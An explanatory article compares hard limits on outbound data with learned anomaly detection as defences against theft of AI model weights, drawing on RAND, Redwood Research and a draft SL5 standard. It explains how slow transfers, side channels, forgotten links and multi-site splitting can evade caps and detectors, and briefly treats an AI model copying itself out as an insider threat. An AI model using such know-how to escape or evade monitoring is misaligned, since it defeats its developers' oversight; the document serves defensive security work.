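# Hard Limits on Outbound Data and Learned Anomaly Detection as Defences Against the Theft of AI Model Weights

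## Model weights, outbound traffic and the two defences

Model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from very large amounts of training data. The developer stores them in a file, which runs to a terabyte or more for a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. A thief working over a network must send much of the file out through the developer's own connections, and two kinds of defence act on this step. An egress cap is an enforced limit on the amount of outbound data per unit of time, regardless of its content. A learned detector is software that learns patterns of normal traffic from past data and flags departures from them. Security specialists disagree about how much either defence can do alone and how much each hinders the people who work behind it.

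### Why a copy is enough, and why size matters

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts. It concentrates on the weights because they embody everything expensive that went into the model: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival rebuilding such a model has to pay for all of this again, while a thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, the network structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it contains much less information and more employees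 need to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

A stolen copy also runs outside the developer's control. A company that serves a model over the internet can filter requests, monitor answers and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a copy on somebody else's machines, and it cannot recall that copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. RAND cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

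Most secrets worth stealing are small. A password takes up a few bytes and an email a few kilobytes, so the data is long gone by the time anyone notices the theft. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, contrasts model weights with dissidents' emails and source code: weights are so large that limiting the volume of outgoing data might protect them. AI companies also hold small secrets, including the techniques and design know-how behind their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that some of the most valuable of these could leak through an overheard phone call and that they have no natural "size defense". Such ideas may be worth more than any single model to a rival able to build on them, but weights are unusual in being slow to move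 while giving a thief a working system at once.

### The stages of a theft over the network

In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its security controls as running from initial entry through lateral movement to final extraction. The same sequence shows where a cap on outbound data and an anomaly detector each act.

Entry means running code or logging in somewhere inside the organisation. An insider can skip this stage. RAND's list of methods includes exploiting outdated software, exploiting flaws that the vendor does not yet know about ("zero-days"), and tricking employees into giving up their credentials. The intrusion at LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

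The first machine a thief controls will rarely hold the weights. Lateral movement means getting from there to a machine that can read them, by gaining wider permissions, exploiting a configuration error or finding an extra copy left on a less protected server. The opportunities for this depend on how many places use the weights. RAND distinguishes five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public-facing service, and installations at other organisations.

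In the next step, extraction, the thief reads the file, perhaps compresses or disguises it, and sends it out of the protected network. Data leaving the network is called egress. Most egress is legitimate and consists of answers to users, research results, logs and administrative traffic. A defender who wants to limit or inspect egress must first route all of it through one or a few links, called chokepoints. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its catalogue of security controls, already asks organisations to connect to outside networks only through "managed interfaces" such as gateways and firewalls. Redwood Research sketches a more drastic version, a data centre with a single entrance for people, power and cables, where physical splitters on the optical fibre feed several separate devices that count the outgoing data.

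An egress cap acts only at this last stage. It doesn't keep intruders out or raise an alarm, but it also doesn't depend on how the thief got in or which machines the thief controls. Redwood Research argues that a limit on uploads might hold even after an attacker has totally compromised the inference servers, the machines that run the model for its users. For this to work, the limit must sit somewhere the attacker cannot change it. A software setting on a compromised server would be worthless, but a cable or simple device that physically cannot carry more than a certain rate is much harder to tamper with over the network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard from a non-profit industry task force, therefore calls for hardware to enforce the limit.

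A learned detector can in principle act earlier, because lateral movement also leaves traces in internal traffic and access logs. In outline, a detector at the boundary estimates what is normal for the network from records of past traffic, such as volumes, destinations, timing and connection lengths. It then scores each new event by how far it departs from that estimate, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. RAND's examples of what to look for include jumps in throughput, changed traffic patterns, long connections, and large amounts of model output that no human could read.

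A lower threshold catches more thefts but also flags more harmless traffic. The share of harmless events that a detector flags is its false-positive rate, and even a small rate can create a lot of work. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, a rate of 0.1 percent produces 1,000 false alarms daily. After an alarm, a person or an automatic system must judge it and cut the connection before enough data has left for the theft to succeed. The detection window is the time between the start of the theft and the moment the connection is cut.

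Both defences leave other routes open. RAND identifies 38 methods of attack in nine categories, including bribery, armed break-in and tampering with suppliers. A thief who walks out with a storage device bypasses the network. Distillation is a separate problem, in which an outsider imitates a model by training a new one on its answers, without access to the weight file.

### RAND's five security levels

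How much protection a company needs depends on whom it wants to stop, and much of the later literature uses RAND's scale, which defines security levels by the attackers they should stop. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs with up to $1,000 and a few days to spend. SL2 should stop professional but opportunistic attackers. SL3 should stop insiders, as well as criminal syndicates roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, involving roughly 100 people and $10 million over a year. SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, involving perhaps 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft to give AI companies the option of reaching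 it by 2028 or 2029.

### Size, rate and time

The arithmetic behind both defences is a single division:

time = size / rate

File sizes are usually given in bytes and network rates in bits per second, so the size has to be multiplied by eight before dividing by the rate. One terabyte (TB) is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A single fast data-centre link can carry 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and at that rate a terabyte leaves in 8 × 10¹² / 10¹¹ = 80 seconds. The table gives the times at slower rates and, for comparison, the times for a 100-megabyte (MB) archive, a plausible size for a body of source code.

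| Outbound rate | 1 TB of weights | 100 MB of source code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 80 seconds |
| 12.7 kbit/s | 20 years | 17.5 hours |

At the top of the table, no person could react in time, and a detector would help only if it could cut the link automatically. A transfer that takes nine days gives a security team enough time to investigate an alarm. Nobody would wait 20 years for a model that newer ones will have overtaken long before. The last rate in the table is a cap of 5 percent of the file per year, one of the values RAND suggests. Under a percentage cap, a file of any size takes the same 20 years, because the allowance grows with the file. The approach does not carry over to ordinary secrets, because source code is so much smaller that it would get out in less than a day at the same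 rate, as the right-hand column shows.

The size used in the division should be the effective size, the smallest amount of data that yields a useful copy, which is less than the size of the stored file. The rate is the total over every outbound route, so a forgotten second link of equal capacity halves the time. But the thief has to share the link with legitimate traffic. If only a tenth of a 10 Mbit/s link is available, a theft that would take nine days at full capacity takes three months. Redwood Research thinks attackers would find it hard to use a large fraction of the outgoing traffic for long without being noticed.

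The thief also chooses the rate, up to whatever the link or the cap allows. Sending the data faster leaves the defender less time to detect the theft, but makes the traffic easier to tell apart from normal activity. On a 1 Gbit/s link with no cap, a thief who uses just 1 percent of the capacity sends out the full terabyte in 9.3 days, and a detector that looks only for large jumps in volume may well miss it. With a cap of 12.7 kbit/s, the theft takes 20 years even at the highest possible rate.

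### The dispute over rate limits

The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but RAND's interviewees were sharply divided over whether a real AI company could work under a cap low enough to hinder theft. Some called limits on the output of systems with access to the weights an incredibly useful tool for prevention that a company could introduce without significantly restricting legitimate use. Others held that such limits are ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. RAND describes the debate as heated and does not say how many experts took each view. Across the interviews, the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed most over the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to reduce productivity and collaboration.

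The two camps may partly have had different systems in mind. If a system's legitimate output is small compared with its weights, a cap can be set just above normal traffic and still delay a thief for years. If users draw many terabytes a month, a cap high enough for them also lets a thief take the weights within the month, and a lower one breaks the service. Thiergart and colleagues propose their cap on the assumption that the protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where this does not hold.

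The first of three positions is to rely on the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing model answers, gives the simplest form of the reasoning, which is that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Thiergart and colleagues likewise rely on the physical limit to bound theft when detection fails, although they want monitoring as well.

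A company that finds a tight cap too restrictive can keep its links fast and rely on detecting unusual traffic instead. The NIST catalogue's techniques against data theft include comparing traffic with its expected volume and type. RAND's benchmarks introduce automated anomaly detection at SL3 and require hardware limits on all outgoing connections at SL4, so a company that climbs the levels in order would have detectors first.

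The remaining position is to use the cap to allow time for detection. The cap then has to delay the thief only for longer than it takes to notice and stop the theft, rather than for years. Anthropic took this approach in 2025 when it introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to finish before being detected.

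## The case for a hard limit on outbound data

Some specialists would rely on a cap mainly because it works whether or not anyone recognises the attack. A firewall rule stops only the traffic its author thought to forbid, and an alarm goes off only when it detects an unusual pattern. Enforcing a cap requires only a count of the bytes that leave. If S is the effective size of the model and C is the cap per year, a thief needs at least S / C years to take the model, whatever the method of entry. Encrypting the data does not shorten that time, and disguising it usually lengthens it, because weights hidden inside ordinary-looking text take up more room than the weights alone.

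Unknown methods of attack are a practical concern at the higher security levels. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical software vulnerabilities reported over a decade, and 21 high-severity ones in nine years in OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. It expects capable attackers to have several unreported flaws available at any time. RAND therefore requires independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail completely: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Once an attacker controls a server, few software controls on it can meet that definition, but a limit built into separate hardware on the outgoing line can, provided the server has no way to alter it.

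The thief could also be an employee, or the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the network as a distinct form of insider threat, and Redwood Research also considered both human thieves and misbehaving models. Either kind of insider may know exactly what the company monitors for, but knowing this does not raise the limit on how much data can leave the network.

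A hard limit is also attractive because it is simple. A device that counts or slows bits does not have to interpret them, so engineers can keep it small, check it thoroughly and install several of different makes. It also saves the company a good deal of code review, and RAND's recommendations introduce the idea for that reason.

### RAND's limits and their arithmetic

At SL3, RAND wants nobody, including authorised staff, to read the weight file directly. Staff may use the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard. The security team can restrict them to a few reviewed functions, such as sending text in and getting text out, or let them work freely on an isolated network in a guarded room. "Interface alternative B" is a compromise that lets authorised users run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but limits the server's total output to keep them from copying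 the weights out.

A function can pass review and still expose a model's weights. RAND points out that a program could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight by its position. A hard limit on outbound data restricts such theft even if nobody anticipated the method.

RAND gives less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year as an example of a suitable limit. It describes a server with one interface for input only and another that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so that a researcher could read no more than "about 100 bits per second". RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts that receive one, for example 50.

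At SL4, the limit covers every continuous connection between the protected setup and the outside world, including those for the public service, and hardware must enforce it. The protected setup may be a single machine or a whole data centre. RAND gives the example of a yearly limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights, across all connections combined, and calls for more research to set the threshold.

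SL5 allows two kinds of storage. The weights may be kept on a completely isolated network, from which at most 50 GB a month may leave by all routes combined, including disks and paper, or on specialised tamper-proof devices that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND expects public services to use such devices, so the monthly limit applies mainly to training and research. It considers the devices far more robust than its other proposals, but in 2024 it knew of no existing implementation.

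The table converts these figures for a model of 1 TB.

| RAND's figure | Output per year | Average rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 percent a year | 10 GB | 2.5 kbit/s | 100 years |
| SL3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.89 kbit/s | 285 years |
| SL3: one quota of 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 3.0 kbit/s | 83 years |
| SL3: 50 quotas of 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 152 kbit/s | 20 months |
| SL4: 5 percent a year | 50 GB | 12.7 kbit/s | 20 years |
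| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 152 kbit/s | 20 months |

The SL3 figures are inconsistent. RAND gives "100 bits per second", but 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND seems to have written bits where it meant bytes. The difference matters little, because a theft at 890 bits per second would still take centuries.

The quotas are a bigger problem. One researcher's 12 GB a year is more than 1 percent of a 1 TB model, and more than three times what an interface limited to 400 KB an hour would let through. Fifty full quotas add up to 60 percent of the model per year. Elsewhere RAND allows up to 100 people this kind of access, and if each had a quota, together they could send out the whole model in ten months. A thief would need to control all the accounts or the software that keeps the tally, but a cap is supposed to hold even against a thief with that much control.

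Applying the 1 percent limit to the server as a whole would close the gap, but fifty researchers would then share 10 GB a year, or about 17 MB each per month instead of 1 GB. RAND's quotas and its percentage would agree only if the model were 60 TB. Anyone using these numbers has to decide whether the quotas or the percentage is the real limit.

SL5's limit is also odd because it is 12 times looser than SL4's for a 1 TB model, although SL5 is meant to stop stronger attackers. The two limits are equal only for a 12 TB model. RAND keeps all SL4 controls in force at SL5, so the limit of 5 percent a year may still apply to the network links, while the 50 GB a month covers everything that leaves, including disks. Several people must also approve whatever leaves the isolated network, such transfers should be rare, and each storage device should hold at most a hundredth of the weights. If so, the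 monthly total is an extra safeguard in case human review fails. A percentage would still be better, because a fixed 50 GB gives less protection if developers learn to build equally capable models in smaller files.

RAND also advises assuming an effective size of a tenth of the stored size or less, which turns 20 months into two.

### An older rule in bits per second

Governments set limits on the speed of leaks long before large language models existed. The US Department of Defense published its criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and updated them in 1985. They include a short chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, on ways a program can pass on information in breach of a system's security policy. In a storage channel, one program writes something that another can read, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the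 machine, and another reads a message from the resulting changes in response time.

Designers could not remove every such channel without slowing the system for its legitimate users, so the guideline grades channels by bandwidth. It classes anything above 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and a system that leaks data that fast can hardly be called secure. A bandwidth below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, administrators should be able to audit the use of any channel that can exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. Developers who wanted one of the higher ratings had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each.

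The rule works like an egress cap. The defender accepts some leakage, limits its rate, and sacrifices performance to lower that limit. The Orange Book's thresholds do not suit model weights, because the secrets it was meant to protect were small. At 100 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaves in less than three seconds, while a terabyte takes about 2,500 years. RAND's SL4 rate for a 1 TB model is more than 100 times the guideline's threshold for a high rate, yet stealing the model at that rate would still take two decades.

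### Building the limit in hardware

A thief who has taken over a server can change its software settings, so the limit has to be enforced elsewhere. A firewall is better, because the thief must then break into a second machine, but firewalls also run complex software and take instructions over the network. From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at security-critical junctions. It wants all traffic between the protected setup and the outside to pass through very simple specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code, and it suggests limiting the rate with low-bandwidth cables.

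Ordinary network cables are much too fast for this. The slowest common Ethernet standard carries 10 Mbit/s, almost 800 times the SL4 rate for a 1 TB model. A serial line, of the kind that once connected terminals to computers, would be slow enough if its speed were fixed in hardware. At 9,600 bits per second, it can carry at most 38 GB a year. But it would also take 14 minutes to deliver a 1 MB file, which few researchers would accept.

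A monthly quota is more convenient than a slow line for people whose work comes in bursts, because the link runs fast until the allowance runs out and a device closes it. But the device has to store a count, which a slow line doesn't need, and an attacker who can reset the count gets a fresh allowance. A quota also fails more suddenly. On a 1 Gbit/s link, SL5's 50 GB can leave in under seven minutes, and if the counter stops working, the whole terabyte can leave in a little over two hours.

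Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the 2024 Redwood Research post, combines the two. The data centre he describes has thick concrete walls, a Faraday cage (a metal shield that blocks radio signals) and the single entrance already described. Data comes in through cables that, if possible, can physically carry signals in only one direction. The few cables that can carry data out are too slow to release the full weights in a reasonable time, even if all the monitoring fails. Some of the meters on these cables could come from an entirely different manufacturing process, in case hardware from the usual one contains a backdoor. They could also show their readings on an attached display instead of connecting to a network, to prevent remote tampering.

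One-way cables need some custom engineering. In an ordinary internet transfer, the receiver sends acknowledgements back to the sender. For a terabyte of incoming data, these can total more than 10 GB, over a fifth of the outbound data SL4 would allow for a 1 TB model in a year. A one-way cable needs a protocol that doesn't use them. Greenblatt expects the outgoing side to need a purpose-built protocol too, because the overhead of standard protocols could exceed the content of short, compressed messages.

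Duplicating the limit makes it much more reliable if the copies are independent. With two limiters of different makes in series, the slower one sets the rate and a thief has to defeat both. If each has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. A shared component or design error would make that chance higher. Meters on a split fibre only report the traffic and don't limit it, but a thief must still evade every one of them. Thiergart and colleagues already require duplication for encryption devices, with at least two from different suppliers in series on each link between two facilities, in line with a "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency.

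Greenblatt estimated a 25 percent chance, roughly, that upload limits could relatively cheaply ensure that nobody gets the weights out without defeating the building's physical security. He gave about a 60 percent chance that restricting uploads and compressing the model's answers is a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. These are guesses by someone who says he is not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the post. Most of his uncertainty was about how much text a model produces over its lifetime compared with the size of its weights. He was more confident about the engineering, and thought a highly committed private company could track and control a data centre's uploads under all but extreme attacks.

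### The draft SL5 Standard

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most developed specification so far. It builds on NIST's control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which lets organisations choose their own technique. For the weights of the most capable models, the draft makes a physical limit on outbound bandwidth the main technique. It still requires monitoring, traffic analysis and incident response, and relies on the physical limit if these fail.

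The limit applies to data leaving what the draft calls a Weight Enclave, a group of machines in a single facility with direct access to the weights. The enclave's AI chips run only code that the organisation has approved and cryptographically signed. The enclaves are inside a larger internal network that has no connection to the internet or any other external network, so a thief who gets data out of an enclave still has to get it out of the surrounding network.

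The isolation also makes the cap more practical, because an enclave has no public customers and its output has to cover only the company's own work. The task force mainly has in mind a developer close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it. The draft's assumption about the size of the weights relative to the output is more plausible in that case than for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. It could still be wrong, since thousands of automated researchers could produce a great deal of text.

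Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within the limit. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the enclave, where their traffic does not count against the limit. The enclave can delete the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the answer, or combine many results into one. The protected model can also send out just a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave carry out.

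The draft does not yet set a bandwidth threshold, which it lists as an open question to be settled according to the size of the model and the attackers the organisation expects. RAND's percentages are therefore still the most specific public proposal for the rate, although RAND offered them only as examples.

### Exits that avoid the link

The bound of S / C years holds only if C covers every way out. Data centres often have extra connections, for instance for backups or remote maintenance, and a forgotten 100 Mbit/s line can leak a terabyte in less than a day. RAND recommends removing everything that can communicate and is not strictly necessary, including cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and USB ports, and then testing the result. Software inside the protected setup should continually try to reach the internet, and a team should search for creative ways out, starting from the server that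 holds the weights. These tests can find forgotten exits but cannot prove that none remain.

Data carried out by people or hidden in objects is harder to limit than data sent over cables. A memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and one full card carried out of the building in a day averages 93 Mbit/s, more than 7,000 times the SL4 rate. Greenblatt would scan everyone who leaves and have maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He concedes that storage devices without metal could get past a detector, and that somebody might drill through a wall or hide a small robot in the building during construction. He replies that forcing thieves into such schemes is already a big win. This seems right for attackers working from abroad, who would otherwise risk very little, but the benefit is smaller against a state that can recruit or threaten an employee.

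Information can also leave through the permitted link without adding to the count. If a compromised machine chooses among eight slightly different delays before each message, every message carries three extra bits in its timing. At 100 messages per second, that is 300 bits per second, or about 2 percent of the SL4 rate for a 1 TB model. Greenblatt expects such side channels to stay negligible, though this may require keeping the computers that operate the cable out of the attacker's control. RAND would add random noise and delays at SL5.

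An intruder who controls the data centre can also run the model there without supervision, and without taking the weights, until someone notices. A cap on outbound data does little against this because the model's answers are small. Greenblatt thinks such use is considerably less bad than theft, since access ends when the company finds the intruder. The intruder could also train a smaller imitation of the model on the company's chips and send that out. This would occupy many chips for a long time, and Greenblatt doubts that it would be easier than training a model elsewhere.

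### Several sites and authorised copies

Companies that serve many users keep copies of the same weights in several data centres. A separate cap at each site limits only the loss from that site, so a thief with access to all of them can take a different part of the file from each. If ten sites each have a cap of 5 percent of the model a year, the thief can take the whole model in two years instead of 20. To keep the total at 5 percent, the company has to divide one budget among all its sites, which gives each of the ten half a percent a year, or about 1.3 kbit/s for a 1 TB model. Every new data centre then lowers the cap at all the others.

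Greenblatt describes a measure that would make such piecemeal theft harder. The company can shuffle the neurons in a layer of a model, along with the weights that connect them, without changing what the model does. If it shuffles them regularly and uses a different order at each site, pieces stolen at different times or from different sites won't fit together. A thief who can run code on the servers could sort the neurons into a standard order before sending the weights out, but Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to do unnoticed.

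The company sometimes has to move the full weights, for example to open a new data centre. To do so over the network, it must temporarily lift the cap, which is then only as strong as the procedure for granting exceptions. RAND's SL3 requirements fix the number of copies in advance and restrict the ability to make them to 20 people. Several of those people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy. A thief who can forge or coerce these approvals can take the whole model at once.

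Thiergart and colleagues avoid the exception by forbidding direct network connections between enclaves. Data too large for the limit travels on encrypted physical media, with guards or other protection, so the network cap can stay in place permanently. This is cleaner, but it could rule out training one model across several sites.

Anyone who copies an encrypted disk in transit has the complete weights and lacks only the key. A 256-bit key passes through a 12.7 kbit/s link in a fiftieth of a second, so no workable cap protects it. The keys must therefore stay inside hardware that never releases them in readable form. The draft requires the AI chips in an enclave to hold their keys in a secure component that the host computer cannot read. When a disk is in transit, the sender and the receiver both need access to the key, and the security of the transfer depends on how they share it.

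### Who can change the cap

A limit in software needs rules about who may edit it. RAND requires at least two people to approve any change to security-relevant code, and at SL4 at least 24 hours must pass between proposal and approval. Without the delay, a thief who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change in the middle of the night. With a hardware limit, the thief would have to get someone into the building, past guards and in view of colleagues, to replace a device. A thief could also tamper with the device before delivery, which is the reason to buy from more than one manufacturer.

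People inside the company can also weaken the limit. A team whose experiment is delayed by a slow link has an honest reason to ask for a faster one, and its managers may agree. RAND wants the security team at SL4 to be able to veto such changes, even commercially important ones. But neither RAND nor the draft sets a binding value for the limit, so a company could install all the right hardware and still choose a limit high enough to let the weights out within weeks.

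Inspectors from outside the company could check the value of the limit. They can measure the top speed of a physical link on the spot, whereas a software setting may change as soon as they leave. Research on verifying how AI developers use their chips is producing relevant equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) treats the link between a data centre and the outside world as the chokepoint for the whole cluster, and places its monitoring there instead of on individual chips or servers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studies bandwidth limits on the connections between AI chips, and notes that this work and the protection of weights can benefit each other.

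## The case for learned detection of unusual traffic

Under a cap, a megabyte of research results uses up as much of the allowance as a megabyte of stolen weights. Supporters of detection want to tell the two apart by signs such as where the data goes, when it is sent and which machine sends it. A company that can recognise a theft this way can cut that one connection and leave everyone else's traffic alone.

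### From traffic records to an alarm

A detector at a chokepoint usually starts from flow records. Routers and firewalls write one for each connection, listing the addresses at both ends, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way. Flow records leave out the content, so they are small enough to keep for months. Encrypting the data doesn't hide its volume or destination.

Software turns these records into features, which are numbers that describe what a machine or account did over some period. Useful features for spotting theft include the outbound volume, the number of new destinations, the time of day and the length of the connections. If the defender can read the content, its randomness is useful too. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

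H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i, out of 256 possible values. A file that repeats one byte has an entropy of 0 bits per byte, English text has between 4 and 5, and encrypted data approaches the maximum of 8. High entropy on a channel that normally carries plain text suggests that somebody is hiding data in it, but the measure doesn't help on a connection that always carries encrypted data.

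The detector then learns a baseline from several weeks of past records. Each machine or group of similar machines usually gets its own baseline, often with separate values for each hour of the week, since traffic differs between Sunday night and Monday noon. The detector scores new activity by its distance from the baseline and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The response can be automatic, such as cutting the connection or making the user log in again. Otherwise an analyst looks up the machine and the destination, calls the account's owner and decides whether the activity is harmless. If it is, the analyst can add it to the baseline. If a thief was already at work while the detector was learning, the theft counts as normal, which is a serious problem.

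### A worked example

Suppose a server with access to the weights sends out 200 MB in an average hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread around the average) of 40 MB. A simple score for an hour in which the server sends x MB is:

z = (x − 200) / 40

With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off above 360 MB. The table shows what happens when a thief adds to the traffic in an otherwise average hour, given a 1 Gbit/s link and a 1 TB model.

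| Thief's rate | Total for the hour | Score | Alarm | Time to take 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB an hour | 300 MB | 2.5 | No | 14 months |
| 220 MB an hour | 420 MB | 5.5 | Yes | 6 months |
| Nearly the whole link | 450,000 MB | 11,245 | Yes | 2.2 hours |

Detection works best in the middle row. The theft would take six months, but the alarm goes off after the first hour, when the thief has copied 220 MB, or about 0.02 percent of the model.

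The result depends on the period over which the detector totals traffic. With hourly totals, a thief who fills the link can take 450 GB, almost half the model, before the first total is complete. Totals for each minute cut this to 7.5 GB. Longer periods make slower thefts easier to detect. If traffic varied independently from hour to hour, the daily total would average 4,800 MB with a standard deviation of about 196 MB, and the thief in the top row, who adds 2,400 MB a day, would score 12. In practice, busy hours tend to cluster, so the gain is smaller, and a thief can go even slower. Most detectors use several periods at once.

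### Rules, statistical baselines and neural models

The general design goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning hypothesised that breaking into a computer system involves using it abnormally, so software should be able to find intrusions in the system's own records. Her model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares every new record with the matching profile, reports departures and updates the profile. It doesn't depend on a particular type of computer, security flaw or attack. One of her examples was an employee leaking documents, who might log in at unusual times or send data to a remote printer they don't normally use.

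The score in the worked example is one of Denning's statistical tests. It flags any value more than d standard deviations from the average. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of values fall that far out, whatever their distribution. For d = 4 this is one in 16, which could mean one or two alarms a day. If the values followed a bell curve, harmless traffic would exceed the threshold only about once in three and a half years. Network traffic comes in bursts and fits a bell curve badly, so the false alarm rate for a given server has to be measured from its own records.

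Denning's model also had a place for fixed rules, and some early systems relied on them. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, described a prototype for the internal network of Los Alamos National Laboratory. To supplement the auditors' manual review, the prototype summarised the activity of each user and the whole network in weekly profiles and compared these with rules written by experts. A modern rule might raise an alarm whenever a server sends more than 1 GB to an outside address at night. Such rules work from the first day and are easy to understand, but a thief who learns of this one can send 0.9 GB. The same limit may also be far too low for a backup server and far too high for a machine that normally sends nothing.

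A statistical baseline solves the latter problem because it adapts to each machine. It can still miss unusual combinations if it checks each feature separately. For example, a backup server might send its usual 500 GB at its usual hour, but to an address that it has contacted only for small software updates. The volume, time and destination are familiar, but the combination is new. Engineers can add statistics for particular pairs of features, but 20 features make 190 pairs.

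Neural networks can learn such combinations from the data. A common type, the autoencoder, compresses a list of features into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list from them. After training on normal traffic, it reconstructs familiar patterns well and strange ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as the anomaly score. Another type predicts the next event in a sequence and gives a high score to events that it predicted were unlikely. Both types need plenty of training data, and both produce a score without a reason, which makes it harder for an analyst to decide whether to disconnect a research cluster. Language models may make this easier because they can describe what seems wrong in a log, although their descriptions can also be wrong.

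### Leaving legitimate traffic alone and acting early

The server in the worked example could not operate under RAND's SL4 limit. For a 1 TB model, the limit of 5 percent a year allows 5.7 MB an hour across all connections, and this one server sends 35 times as much. With a detector instead of a limit, it can carry on as before, and so can a public service that sends far more. The company disrupts legitimate work only when it blocks traffic because of a false alarm. This is the main attraction of detection for the RAND interviewees who opposed output limits. However, the companies with the most traffic to protect from a cap may also have the most varied traffic, which makes a baseline harder to learn.

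Detection can also stop a theft before any weights leave. An intruder who starts on an employee's laptop has to find the weights first, and may log in to machines that the employee never uses, scan internal addresses or request new permissions, all of which leave records. RAND adds honeypots at SL3, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. No employee has access to the server, so any attempt to open the file is suspicious. According to RAND, many experts believe honeypots are ineffective, but honeypots show how much easier detection becomes when the baseline of normal use is simple.

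An early alarm lets the company expel the intruder and find out how they got in. A cap gives no warning, so an intruder who fails to get the weights past it can stay inside for months looking for a way around it.

### Secrets too small for a cap

An AI company has many valuable files that are much smaller than its main model, such as fine-tuning adapters, which are sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. In the common low-rank method, developers leave a d × d weight matrix unchanged and train two thin matrices, d × r and r × d, whose product is added to it. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, the thin matrices contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the original's 67 million. At that ratio, an adapter for a 1 TB model is about 4 GB. A thief needs the original model to use the adapter, but that model may be public or already stolen.

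The next table shows how long it takes to send such secrets out at 12.7 kbit/s, the SL4 rate for a 1 TB model, and which signs a detector might find.

| Secret | Size | Time at 12.7 kbit/s | Possible sign of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.02 seconds | An unfamiliar program reads the key |
| Fine-tuning adapter | 4 GB | 29 days | A new destination, or an unusual account opens the file |
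| Small model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each | 4 GB | 29 days | The same |
| Idea for a better training method | A few sentences | Under a second | None on the network if someone passes it on in conversation |

RAND warns that its rate-limiting approach may no longer be viable if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities. Detecting theft by traffic volume would also become harder. At 100 MB an hour, the rate that went unnoticed in the hourly totals, a thief could take 4 GB in 40 hours. To detect the theft of small secrets, a detector therefore has to rely on who opened the file, with which program, and where the data went. It needs records from servers, laptops and document stores as well as from the outgoing link.

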